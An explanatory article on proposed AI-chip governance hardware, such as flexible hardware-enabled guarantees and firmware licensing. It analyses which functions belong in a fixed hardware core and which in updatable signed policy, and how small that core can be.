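# A small fixed hardware core with updatable governance policy in AI chips

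## What a fixed core with updatable policy is, and who has proposed it

A fixed core with updatable policy is a proposed way of building rules into the chips that train and run AI models. The fixed core is a small part of the hardware that nobody can alter after manufacture. It controls which software may run on the chip and keeps a few records that nobody can reset. The policy, or ruleset, is signed software that authorised parties can replace. It sets rules such as how much computation a training run may use or what the chip must record about it. The best-developed version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and an added "guarantee processor" that observes the chip and can apply rules to it.

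Governance proposals focus on AI chips because few firms make them and a large model needs many of them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while hardware is a physical object. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule enforced only on those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Deciding what the rule should be is harder, because the risks change faster than the hardware does.

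### The building blocks

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Firmware is software that is stored on a device and runs on the device's own small processors. It starts the chip and manages its basic functions, beneath any software the user installs.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. A chip that only checks signatures therefore needs to store only the public key, which does not need to be secret.

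Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware carrying an accepted signature, normally the manufacturer's. The check establishes who approved the firmware, but not whether it is any good, and an old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. Rollback protection addresses this by storing a minimum version number that can only rise and preventing the device from starting firmware below it.

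Attestation lets an outsider learn what a device is running. The device collects facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so a regulator can tell a real statement from a forged one.

### Two pure designs and their drawbacks

Suppose a government wants every accelerator to obey some limit. One course is to wire the limit into the silicon. No update can then remove it, no stolen key switches it off, and an attacker has to alter the circuits of each chip. The drawbacks are these:

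1. Nobody can repair it. A design error goes out in every chip sold. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, raise this even against a minimal permanent rule: if it turned out to contain a security hole, nobody could patch the hole without the cooperation of the chips' users.
2. Nobody can revise it. By the figures of O'Gara and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. At that pace, a limit level with the largest run of its day would stand at about a sixty-fourth of the largest run three years later. A wired limit also has no exceptions, so it binds the trusted laboratory as tightly as the smuggler.
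3. It arrives late. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add new circuits to all the leading accelerator designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips drop out of frontier work. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in all, and chips already sold never get the rule.

The opposite course puts the whole rule in firmware. The manufacturer can then correct it, tighten it, or send it to chips already in data centres. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, guessed that a reasonably robust licensing scheme of this kind would take six months to develop, where a hardware version would need two to four years. This design has drawbacks of its own, numbered here in the same series:

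4. Whoever holds the signing key can weaken or remove the rule. Petrie considers both a thief who takes the manufacturer's key and an employee who slips a back door into an official release.
5. The same key can impose rules that chip owners never agreed to, including one that makes the chip report on its owner.
6. Owners can stay on old firmware. Rollback protection prevents a return to an earlier version, but it does not make anyone install a later one. A single flawed release also remains usable on every chip whose stored minimum has not yet risen past it.
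7. The rule hangs on one check at start-up. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual attack: load altered firmware, then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Repeating the important steps helps. A split design inherits this problem, since its core makes the same check.

The split is meant to avoid most of the listed problems by fixing in hardware only what has to outlast every update. A careless split would instead combine a core that nobody can repair with a policy that a key holder can abuse.

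### From power-on to the first permitted computation

Petrie's 2024 scheme applies the division between fixed core and updatable policy to an existing chip, Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. Nvidia's product brief lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation among the chip's features, so Petrie infers that it has the hardware the scheme needs. However, it is unclear how much protected memory the chip has to spare.

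When the board powers on, a security device that Nvidia calls the CEC checks the signature on the GPU's firmware and compares the firmware's version number with the stored minimum. If either check fails, the GPU does not start.

If both succeed, the firmware searches the chip's permanent memory for an operating licence, a small signed file containing an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, and a licence number. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is about a week of continuous work at 1.5 gigahertz. The firmware accepts the file only if the chip identity matches, the licence number is higher than any used before, the allowance is sensible (not negative, for example), and the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the licence number, so that the same file will not work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can run computations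 only after this step. The meter counts down as the clock ticks, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and the firmware searches for a licence again. The chip doesn't need a network connection, because the owner can request licences by e-mail and load them by hand.

In Petrie's design, the fixed core consists only of the signature check, the rising version counter and the chip's identity, none of which is specific to licensing. The licensing code is firmware, and Petrie stores the regulator's public key in the firmware file too. Only the manufacturer can sign a changed version of that file. One ordinary update from the manufacturer could therefore change who counts as the regulator, though Petrie does not dwell on this.

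The flexHEG papers propose two changes to this arrangement. First, the licence would also carry a minimum firmware version, so a chip running an outdated policy would stop working when its current licence expired. Second, an update would need signatures from at least k of n named approvers, whereas Petrie's scheme relies on a single manufacturer.

### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

The distinction between core and policy is much older than AI chips. Around 1970 Per Brinch Hansen gave the RC 4000 computer a small nucleus on which others could build different kinds of operating systems. In 1975 Roy Levin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described how their Hydra system kept mechanisms in a protected kernel and left policies, such as how to schedule programs, to software outside it that users could replace. Hydra's designers could still rewrite the kernel, though, which chip designers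 cannot do with a circuit once the chip is made.

Two reports brought the idea to AI chips in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only with a current signed licence, and a "fixed set" scheme that limits which chips can work together on one training run. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was invalid or out of date, or if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one. Officials could then change export rules by software update. CNAS estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Petrie's firmware scheme followed in April as a quick,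 minimal version of the same licensing idea, and he acknowledged that without new hardware it remained open to physical attack.

FlexHEG appeared that August. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) presented two requirements as distinguishing the idea from other proposals. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers must have as much flexibility as possible without changes to the hardware. The first requirement favours hardware and the second favours software, which is the case for splitting the design between them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues dated 23 August 2024, developed the memo into a design with specific components. They included an interlock, through which data entering or leaving the accelerator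 would pass, and regular compulsory updates, perhaps every three months. To keep the updates from becoming steadily more intrusive, chips could always fall back to one permanently approved baseline ruleset, such as a cap on how many chips may work together.

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the fuller April 2025 report. Its three parts cover the overall idea, the technical options and the uses in international security.

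Later designs mostly fix more in hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the licence check from firmware into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit controls a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data, and needs its own authorisation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that slow a GPU by adjustable amounts by restricting its cache and shared memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The design separates the decision to throttle from the circuits that carry it out, so any detection method could supply the trigger, provided the signal's path to the circuits is as well protected as the circuits themselves. *Resourced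 Authority* (2026) describes a design for governing AI agents in which a signed licence sets a compute budget that can be changed, while the hardware enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed.

| Design | Fixed at manufacture | Updatable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security module, CNAS, January 2024 | Module that blocks the chip without current firmware and, where required, a licence | Firmware, software, licences |
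| Firmware licensing, Petrie, April 2024 | Signature check, version counter, chip identity | Licensing code, regulator's public key, licences |
| Interim flexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues, August 2024 | Secure processor with firmware check and rollback protection, interlock, tamper response; optionally one permanent baseline ruleset | All other rules, the list of approvers, the update interval |
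| FlexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues, April 2025 | Guarantee processor and enclosure | Methods of verification, optional enforced rules, the list of approvers |
| Embedded off-switch, Petrie, September 2025 | Thousands of licence-checking circuits and their public keys | The decision to grant licences |
| Throttling circuits, Ma and Forzani, July 2026 | Four controls on the GPU's memory system | The detection method that triggers them |
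| Signed budget, *Resourced Authority*, August 2026 | Maximum budget | Budget, time window and policy in each licence |

The middle column is partly inference because the flexHEG papers require firmware verification and rollback protection but don't fully list what must stay unalterable. RAND's report has no row because it surveys mechanisms without specifying one device.

Fixing more in hardware leaves less that an update can repair, and the embedded off-switch is the clearest example. Its public keys are part of the circuit, so no one can misconfigure them after manufacture. But if a thief obtained the matching private key, no update could stop existing chips from accepting its signatures. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys and requiring several parties to sign. He also notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the private keys would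 permanently disable the chips.

It is unclear how much of this anyone could build soon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. He warns that the critical ones need years of research, while the concentration of chipmaking that makes them practical may not last. The Chip Security Act, a pending US bill, would not require this design. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would accept a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism.

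### From automatic enforcement to verification

The definition of FlexHEG changed between 2024 and 2025, and with it the purpose of a fixed core. David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, had in mind a device that enforced a multilaterally agreed ruleset by itself. It would have no software bugs or physical weaknesses. It would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The ruleset would also restrict future rulesets, so no later update could remove these protections.

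Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, came to think that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can observe a computation but not its purpose. For example, a search for security holes looks the same whether the person running it means to fix them or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are also not defined precisely enough for an automatic check to stop someone determined to cheat. When the chip cannot determine whether a rule has been met, someone outside has to receive some information. Relying fully on the device would also require it to be almost flawless, and nobody could justify assuming that before the technology had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. States might also regard a binding ruleset as a violation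 of their sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that early devices could restrict future rules at all.

The 2025 definition still requires the device to be transparent and updatable, and its basic functions to work without contact with an authority, but it no longer requires the device to enforce anything. Enforced rules are one of several possible configurations. In another, owners can use the guarantee processor only to prove things about their own computing, sharing as little as the proof allows. Binding commitments fall between these two, with an owner voluntarily accepting a rule and being unable to withdraw for a set period.

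This was more a change of emphasis than a new idea, since the interim report had already described verifiable claims about training runs at some length. Dalrymple seems to have accepted the change. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay Ammann and Dalrymple wrote after the three-part report, presents the guarantee processor as a means of verification that can "optionally" be used for enforcement.

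Verification and enforcement place very different demands on a core. Petrie and Aarne point out that a device meant only for verification can leave updates voluntary, because each attestation shows which set of guarantees it refers to, and that an enclosure that reveals tampering afterwards is enough. A device meant to enforce rules has to be able to stop the accelerator, make the owner install new policy, and disable the chip before an attacker can get past the guarantee logic. Petrie and colleagues judge that verification without forced updates, perhaps with binding commitments, is the most likely way to preserve the spirit of the original vision, because such a chip could not compel its owner to report anything. The core could presumably be simpler too, but it would not stop anyone from breaking the rules, and its value would depend on what other governments did with the evidence.

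## Deciding which functions can never be changed

A designer who divides a device into a fixed core and an updatable policy has to decide which side each function belongs on. The flexHEG papers give requirements but no rule for sorting them. Petrie and Aarne list 25, including accurate timekeeping and a secure update process, but requiring accurate timekeeping doesn't settle whether firmware may reset the clock. They ask for "unmodifiable structure" for only one purpose, a commitment never to deploy certain kinds of update, so a designer has to infer most of what else should be fixed.

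### A test for permanence

One workable test for whether a function belongs in the fixed core is whether some party could otherwise use or block an update to escape a constraint meant to bind that party. If nobody could, the function should stay in firmware, because a flaw in the core lasts as long as the chip does. The test covers only escapes through updates. Drilling or voltage glitching may still defeat a fixed circuit, and the secure enclosure must protect against those attacks.

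The owner has physical possession of the chip and controls its power, its network connection and which files reach it. The owner can't sign an update, but can load altered firmware, restore an old version or ignore a new one. The core therefore has to reject unsigned firmware, store the lowest permitted version number, and keep the accelerator off until accepted firmware turns it on. The rule that makes a policy expire can stay outside the core, as long as the owner can't turn back the clock. An owner who blocks the next update is still running the current one, which contains the expiry rule, and can't remove that rule without a signature.

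Approvers are in the opposite position. Once k of them agree, they can rewrite anything in firmware, so a constraint on k approvers acting together has to lie outside firmware. Examples are bans on copying the chips' private keys and on destroying chips remotely. Approvers can also cause harm by refusing to sign updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how an approver that had found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could disable everyone else's this way. It proposes letting some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. This rule can be kept in firmware if the designer is worried only about a single obstructive approver, who can't rewrite it alone. It needs to be permanent only if the designer also worries about k approvers acting together.

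A circuit cannot distinguish an approver's signature from one that a thief made with the approver's key. *Resourced Authority* concludes that whoever holds the signing key for licences is in effect the governing authority, so the arrangements for keeping that key are a basic assumption of the whole scheme.

The test covers what the manufacturer can do after a chip is sold, but not before. After sale, the manufacturer might sign updates, as it does on today's chips. If the approvers are supposed to control the policy, the core must not give the manufacturer a way to bypass them, such as a factory test mode or a separately signed extension to the boot code. Before sale, the manufacturer makes the core and could build in a weakness that no update could fix. Only inspection of the design and of finished chips can constrain the manufacturer at that stage.

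### Dalrymple's two guarantees

In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) used three standard terms from information security to divide the guarantees between owner and authority. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody else can alter it, and availability means nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation.

The owner must be able to trust the device to protect confidentiality and integrity, regardless of future firmware updates. No authority may use it for covert surveillance. The governing authority must be able to trust the device on availability, so its limits on which computations can run must hold whatever the owner tries, even with secret help from foreign governments. A physical attack should leave the chip useless and its data unreadable.

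The device may restrict availability only under openly disclosed policies, so the authority has no secret way to shut down an owner's device. The device's core functions must work without a network connection, or with a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. In Dalrymple's example of location checking by satellite, an antenna receives authenticated signals and passes them inward through the diode. Authorised parties should be able to update the policy quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to emergencies. They should also be able to change the rules for updating and irreversibly rule out certain future policies.

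The core has to protect the owner even if the firmware is untrustworthy, which means restricting what firmware can reach. But it also has to give the authority a guarantee that holds even if the owner is untrustworthy, and for that the firmware needs a wide view of the accelerator and the power to stop it. These needs conflict over memory access. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues proposed letting the secure processor write directly to the accelerator's memory so that it could, for example, randomise a model's starting weights. But firmware that can write random weights can also corrupt trained ones. Petrie and Aarne worry about this kind of sabotage, in which a state introduces small unpredictable errors to hold back a rival's development, much as Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges. A permanently read-only connection would satisfy Dalrymple's integrity requirement but rule out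 any policy that needs to write to memory.

Encryption causes a similar conflict. FlexHEG devices would encrypt the data passing between them so that eavesdroppers couldn't steal or alter it. But the owner couldn't read the data either, so they couldn't confirm that it contains only what it should.

The two guarantees are still largely compatible, because stopping a computation and leaking its data require different connections. A core can let firmware switch off the accelerator without letting the firmware contact the outside world except through the owner.

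### Boot code, signature check and version counter

The first code to run is the clearest candidate for being made permanent. It decides what runs next, so anyone able to replace it could skip every later check. Designers usually store it in mask ROM, whose contents are part of the circuit pattern. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a specification for giving a device its cryptographic identity at start-up, counts such code as hardware, which it defines as anything "immutable by design after manufacturing".

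Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, shows how little the permanent part needs to contain. NCC Group (2023), a security firm that audited the design, described three layers: the unalterable ROM, alterable code that loads the main firmware, and the main firmware. Caliptra's developers had correctly fixed all the audit's findings by 13 October 2023. On chips already made, they could have repaired the two alterable layers but not the ROM. One-way state, such as a row of fuses, can't replace boot code because it only stores data and can't execute instructions.

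The signature check belongs with the boot code. If it wrongly accepts a file, anybody's firmware can run, and if it wrongly rejects every file, the chip never starts. Designers have more choice about how to store the keys it checks against. Petrie wired them into the circuit of his embedded off-switch, while Caliptra uses one-way state, which generally allows only as many corrections as were set aside in advance. According to the fuse list from the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains Caliptra, fuses store a 384-bit fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys, and further fuses can mark keys as revoked. An operator can thus retire a stolen key without replacing the chip, but only a limited number of times, because the revocation field has four bits for one signature scheme and 32 for another.

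The version counter, by definition, can only increase. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) call rollback protection critical for firmware-based rules that change over time. Even a device that enforces nothing needs rollback protection. Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner could otherwise attest to having installed the latest update and then quietly return to the old version.

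Caliptra sets aside 128 fuse bits for its version number. If each increase blows one fuse, they would last 32 years with an update every three months, but only about 21 hours with Dalrymple's ten-minute updates. A device with fast policy updates therefore needs two counters. Fuses can record the minimum firmware version, which rises only when a release fixes a serious vulnerability. The policy number can be stored in battery-backed memory, with a circuit that can only increase it.

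Two mistakes would be hard to undo. The first is issuing a signed release with the highest possible version number, which would exhaust the counter and make the chip reject every later release with a normal number. The core can prevent this by letting each update raise the minimum by at most one step. The second is shipping a chip with an unlocked fuse that can disable rollback protection. Caliptra's list includes such a fuse, a single bit that turns version checking off when set. It may be useful in development, but an owner who could set it after purchase could permanently disable rollback protection, so the factory has to lock it before the chip leaves. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, writing a check value over a group of fuses prevents further changes to that group for the life of the device.

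### Holding the accelerator off and keeping time

When a chip powers on, no firmware has yet passed a check, so something simpler than firmware has to keep the accelerator off. Petrie's off-switch does this with an allowance that starts at zero and permits no operations until a valid licence raises it. In a flexHEG device, the equivalent would be a gate that stays closed until accepted firmware opens it, and closes again if that firmware stops responding. Only the gate and its closed starting position are permanent, while the decision about when to open it is policy. The gate can't rely on one-way state because it has to open and close many times.

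A flaw can leave the gate open, so that the chip can't enforce any policy, or shut, so that the owner can't use the chip. Concentrating control in one guarantee processor makes it easier to harden, as Ansari notes, but creates a single point of failure.

The onboard clock needs protection because the owner controls the chip's power. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, updates expire according to this clock, so an owner who could set it back would never have to install another update. A real-time clock has to keep running while the chip is off, which requires a battery. The interim report proposes powering the clock from the battery that runs the tamper sensors, and also triggering the tamper response if that battery fails. Counting working cycles instead avoids the need to keep a clock running while the chip is off, but Petrie and Aarne note that owners could leave chips idle to save up permitted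 time. They suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

Petrie's off-switch doesn't use a clock, because its allowance is a number of operations that returns to zero whenever the power goes off. To stop an owner from using one licence twice, each request contains a fresh number, called a nonce, and the licence is valid only for that number. The core therefore doesn't need a clock if the policy only limits how much work a chip does between licences, but it does need one for rules that mention dates or commitments that last a fixed period.

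If there is a clock, a signed correction should be able to move it forward but never back. If the clock runs fast or a faulty signal pushes it ahead, the chip's policy expires early, and because the clock can't be set back, the approvers would have to issue an extension.

### The device secret and hidden outgoing data

Attestation depends on a private key that only the device holds. If firmware could read the key, the approvers could sign an update that copied it out. They could then forge statements from that device for years, and no later update could delete the copy. An owner who obtained the key could make an ordinary computer pass as a compliant chip. The core must therefore use the key for the firmware without revealing it.

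OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, already works this way. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the start-up code erases the seed and private key of the chip's factory identity before handing control to the owner's software. The chip also hides another root key from software to prevent anyone from impersonating the chip's owner, and derives that key partly from a value tied to the software in use.

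The secret is data, so one-way state is enough for it. Caliptra stores a 512-bit seed in fuses that the factory can lock. Its provisioning guide makes an exception for secrets, which an operator may erase when taking a device out of service. Erasure doesn't help an owner cheat, because a chip without its secret can't attest to anything, but it would help a saboteur, so the core also has to control who can order it. A weak secret is worse than an erased one, because if the factory generated predictable values or kept copies, someone could forge attestations from every chip in the batch. A device that only checks licences doesn't have this problem, because it holds no secret.

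Dalrymple's confidentiality guarantee requires something in the core to prevent future firmware from secretly sending data out. Limits on future rules could do this, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could enforce them. The guarantee processor could instead have no network connection of its own, so that every message has to pass through equipment the owner controls. This barrier is cruder, but it doesn't depend on understanding the rules. An owner with especially sensitive work could add a data diode. Only the absence of a private connection has to be permanent, and the owner can add the other protections outside the chip.

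Such a barrier can't reveal what an encrypted or random-looking message contains. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use his off-switch to extract data secretly, yet each of its circuits sends out a random 128-bit nonce when it requests a licence. Encrypted stolen data sent in place of the nonce would look the same. With 10,000 circuits on a chip, one round of requests could carry 160 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a large model's weights but ample for encryption keys. Petrie's circuits are fixed, so they could leak data this way only if the flaw were built in at the factory. In a flexHEG device, updatable firmware might write the requests, so a signed update could also cause the leak.

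Petrie also describes a version without random numbers, since the integrity of a random number generator is hard to verify. It instead uses numbers that combine each circuit's identity with a rising count of the licences it has used. An owner could predict these numbers and would notice any that were wrong. Such predictable messages, signed but not encrypted, would suit licence requests and attestations. They can't replace encrypted traffic between chips, so the owner would still have to trust the firmware to some extent. A stricter barrier that blocked all unreadable output would also stop chips from working together securely.

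### Replacing the approvers

The list of approvers can't be permanent. Keys leak, governments change, and Dalrymple wanted an arrangement that could begin with one state or a few and add others later without new hardware. But if a valid update can change the list in any way, the first k approvers to sign one could use it to end the k-of-n rule.

The solution is to fix the rule for replacing the list and leave the list itself changeable. Dalrymple calls this "a quorum to change the quorum". It could work as follows:

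1. At assembly, the factory writes the first approvers' public keys into the device, as Aarne and Petrie propose, and locks them.
2. The current approvers sign a new list, which carries a serial number one higher than the last.
3. The core checks the signatures against the list in force. If enough are valid, it stores the new list and raises a counter to match its serial number.
4. From then on, the core accepts only signatures from the new list.

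Without the counter, an owner could restore an earlier list and use keys stolen from approvers who had since left.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a simpler rule of the same type, under which either the chip's creator or the previous owner must endorse a new owner's key. The creator's key is stored in an extension to the boot code and is protected by that extension's signature. This arrangement suits a company's security chip, but in a device meant to bind its manufacturer, it would leave a way to bypass the approvers.

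The flexHEG papers don't make this rule permanent. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change both the list and the logic that checks signatures. k approvers could then replace the whole system with one in which one member's signature is enough, and could hide the change in a large firmware file. If the rule were permanent, they would have to produce a separate list that anyone could read.

How much more the rule achieves depends on its threshold. If four of six signatures are enough for everything, the rule stops three approvers, or a thief with three keys, but four approvers can still sign a list that omits the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, so changing the list could require all six signatures. That would protect each approver from expulsion, but it would also let each keep its seat forever, and if one lost its key, nobody could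 ever change the list again. The interim report left stolen keys, deleted keys and changes to the voting parties as open questions. A designer who makes the rule permanent has to settle them before the first chip is made.

### Keeping the tamper response out of reach

The tamper response wipes a device's secrets when sensors detect a break-in, and may also destroy the accelerator. The guarantee processor handles every other security decision, but in 2025 Petrie and colleagues put tamper detection and response in a separate unit so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Firmware control would have let software adjust the sensors after a false alarm.

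The test supports them for two reasons. If firmware could disarm the response, an owner could exploit a firmware bug to do so before opening the enclosure. And if firmware could trigger the response, k approvers, or a thief with their keys, could destroy every chip that installed their update. The interim report already required that nobody be able to trigger the response maliciously at scale.

A remote destruction command would also fail to reach the chips it was meant for. In discussing licences, Petrie and colleagues observe that an owner can block any "stop" signal because the owner controls what reaches the device. A smuggler would block a destruction order to stolen chips, while a law-abiding data centre that installed updates promptly would receive it. Expiring licences avoid this problem because the chip stops when no new licence arrives. The shutdown is also reversible, since a new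 licence restores the chip.

Separation makes errors in the sensors permanent, because no update can correct them. Sensors that are too sensitive to heat or vibration will destroy good accelerators, and sensors that miss a method of attack will continue to miss it. The interim report therefore recommends thorough testing of the false-alarm rate. A designer could still allow a one-way signal from the response circuit to the guarantee processor, so that the device can report a sensor fault while it still works. The result of a response is also one-way state, because the destructive version can work by permanently altering many tiny fuses across the accelerator.

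### The functions sorted

The flexHEG papers often state that a function must exist without stating that it must be permanent, so the last column separates the two.

| Class | Function | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logic | First boot code and signature check | Function stated, permanence inferred |
| Fixed logic | Gate that holds the accelerator off at power-on | Control of the accelerator stated, permanence and closed start inferred |
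| Fixed logic | Rule for replacing the approver list | Inferred; the papers let updates change it |
| Fixed logic | Tamper detection and response | Separation from the guarantee processor stated, permanence inferred |
| Fixed logic | Barrier between firmware and the device secret | Inferred, with OpenTitan as precedent |
| Fixed logic | No private network connection | Ban on hidden reporting stated, this method inferred |
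| Fixed logic | Read-only access to accelerator memory | Inferred; the interim report wanted write access |
| One-way state | Minimum firmware version | Stated |
| One-way state | First approver list | Installation at assembly stated, locking inferred |
| One-way state | Revoked keys | Inferred, with Caliptra as precedent |
| One-way state | Device secret | Secret stated, locking inferred |
| One-way state | Time | Clock stated, forward-only movement inferred |
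| One-way state | Fuses altered after tampering | Stated as an option |
| Changeable with authorisation | Current approver list and number of signatures | Stated |
| Changeable with authorisation | Policy, methods of verification, update lifetimes | Stated |
| Freely changeable | Channel that delivers updates and licences | Stated |
| Freely changeable | The owner's own models, data and software | Inferred |

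A device meant only for verification needs fewer of these fixed functions. Its owner may run any computation, so it does not need the gate, and it needs the clock only if attestations must carry dates. Its tamper response must wipe the secrets but can leave the accelerator intact. It still needs the boot code, signature check, version counter and protected secret, because a flaw in any of them could allow a false attestation, which is what this device must prevent.

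## Estimating how large the fixed core must be

Few functions have to be permanent, but even a signature check needs a processor, some memory and cryptographic code. The classic standard for judging whether such a core is small enough comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile and able to write programs. The study set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor.

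A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equated the size requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

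The core has to be small because testing alone can't show that it is secure. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but Anderson pointed out that even a failed attack would prove little, since the result depends on the attackers' skill. Trying every input works only for very simple circuits. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Checking the core therefore requires reasoning about its design, which gets harder as more parts interact.

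Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended the check when the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If GCOS III itself counts as the reference monitor at those moments, then the monitor, with its supporting software, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

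By the same argument, the core of an AI chip includes any component that can let the accelerator run without a check, whatever its designer calls it.

### Root, gate and policy engine

"Core" can mean any of three parts of a chip, which differ in size by orders of magnitude. The root checks signatures and version numbers to decide which firmware may start. The gate can stop the accelerator. The policy engine runs the updatable rules to decide whether a computation complies. A flexHEG guarantee processor would do the policy engine's work and probably some of the work of the root and the gate.

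Only the root and the gate must be entirely unalterable. The policy engine's circuits are also fixed, as in any chip, but its software can be updated.

### The root

OpenTitan's first production chip, Earl Grey, is a good reference for the size of the root because it is a complete security microcontroller with a public design. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks. OpenTitan's datasheet lists 32 kibibytes (KiB, units of 1,024 bytes) of ROM, 2 KiB of one-time-programmable memory, 128 KiB of main memory and a 100-megahertz processor.

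The code may need less than 32 KiB. Osorio, in *[hw/rom] Increase ROM size to 32kB*, thought 16 KiB might be enough but wanted spare room while the features were still changing. At about three bytes per instruction, a full 32 KiB ROM would hold around 11,000 instructions, roughly a twentieth of the lower figure for GCOS III.

The ROM stays small because it has few tasks. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes it setting up the hardware, checking the signature on the next stage and jumping to that stage. The next stage, ROM_EXT, handles tasks such as transferring the chip to a new owner, and the chip's creator can replace it with a newly signed version. The chip has two slots for ROM_EXT, so if the preferred copy fails its check, the ROM tries the other. OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT* documents a version for validating the silicon, with a code region of about 22 kilobytes. The permanent stage and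 the first replaceable stage therefore total about 55 kilobytes at most.

Roots are growing, though. Earl Grey 2, which is still in development, has 192 KiB of ROM according to OpenTitan's datasheet, six times as much as its predecessor. Caliptra's ROM allocation doubled from 48 KiB in the first generation to 96 KiB in the second. New cryptography is probably one cause, since both designs have added a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Besides checking signatures, Caliptra's ROM derives cryptographic keys and has separate procedures for cold starts, warm resets and updates, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification. A full 192 KiB ROM could hold about 65,000 instructions, not far below the roughly 100,000 at which Anderson considered an operating system virtually impossible to validate.

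A larger root is also harder to leave unpatched. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a second ROM partition that accepts signed patches, for chips that combine many functions and may have no built-in flash memory. Each such chip may need new ROM code, which makes it more likely that a bug will escape testing. Patching is sensible in a commercial product, but in a governance chip it would let whoever holds the patch key rewrite part of the supposedly fixed core. A designer who wants to avoid patches therefore has a strong reason to keep the root small.

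The best-known proof of software on this scale is of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small innermost part of an operating system. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the kernel's C code behaves as specified, given certain assumptions about the hardware and other components. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took around 20, including work on tools, and ran to about 200,000 lines. A boot ROM has a simpler job than seL4, so size alone shouldn't prevent a proof of the root. Proof tools have also improved since 2009, so these figures are not an upper limit.

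Code size understates the work, because the ROM relies on the circuits that run it. Earl Grey has 34 distinct hardware blocks, according to *OpenTitan's RTL Freeze* by lowRISC, which maintains OpenTitan. OpenTitan as a whole has more than 446,000 lines of hardware description, including tests. An AI chip's root could omit many of Earl Grey's blocks, such as the USB connection, but it would still need the processor, the memory controllers and some of the cryptographic circuits.

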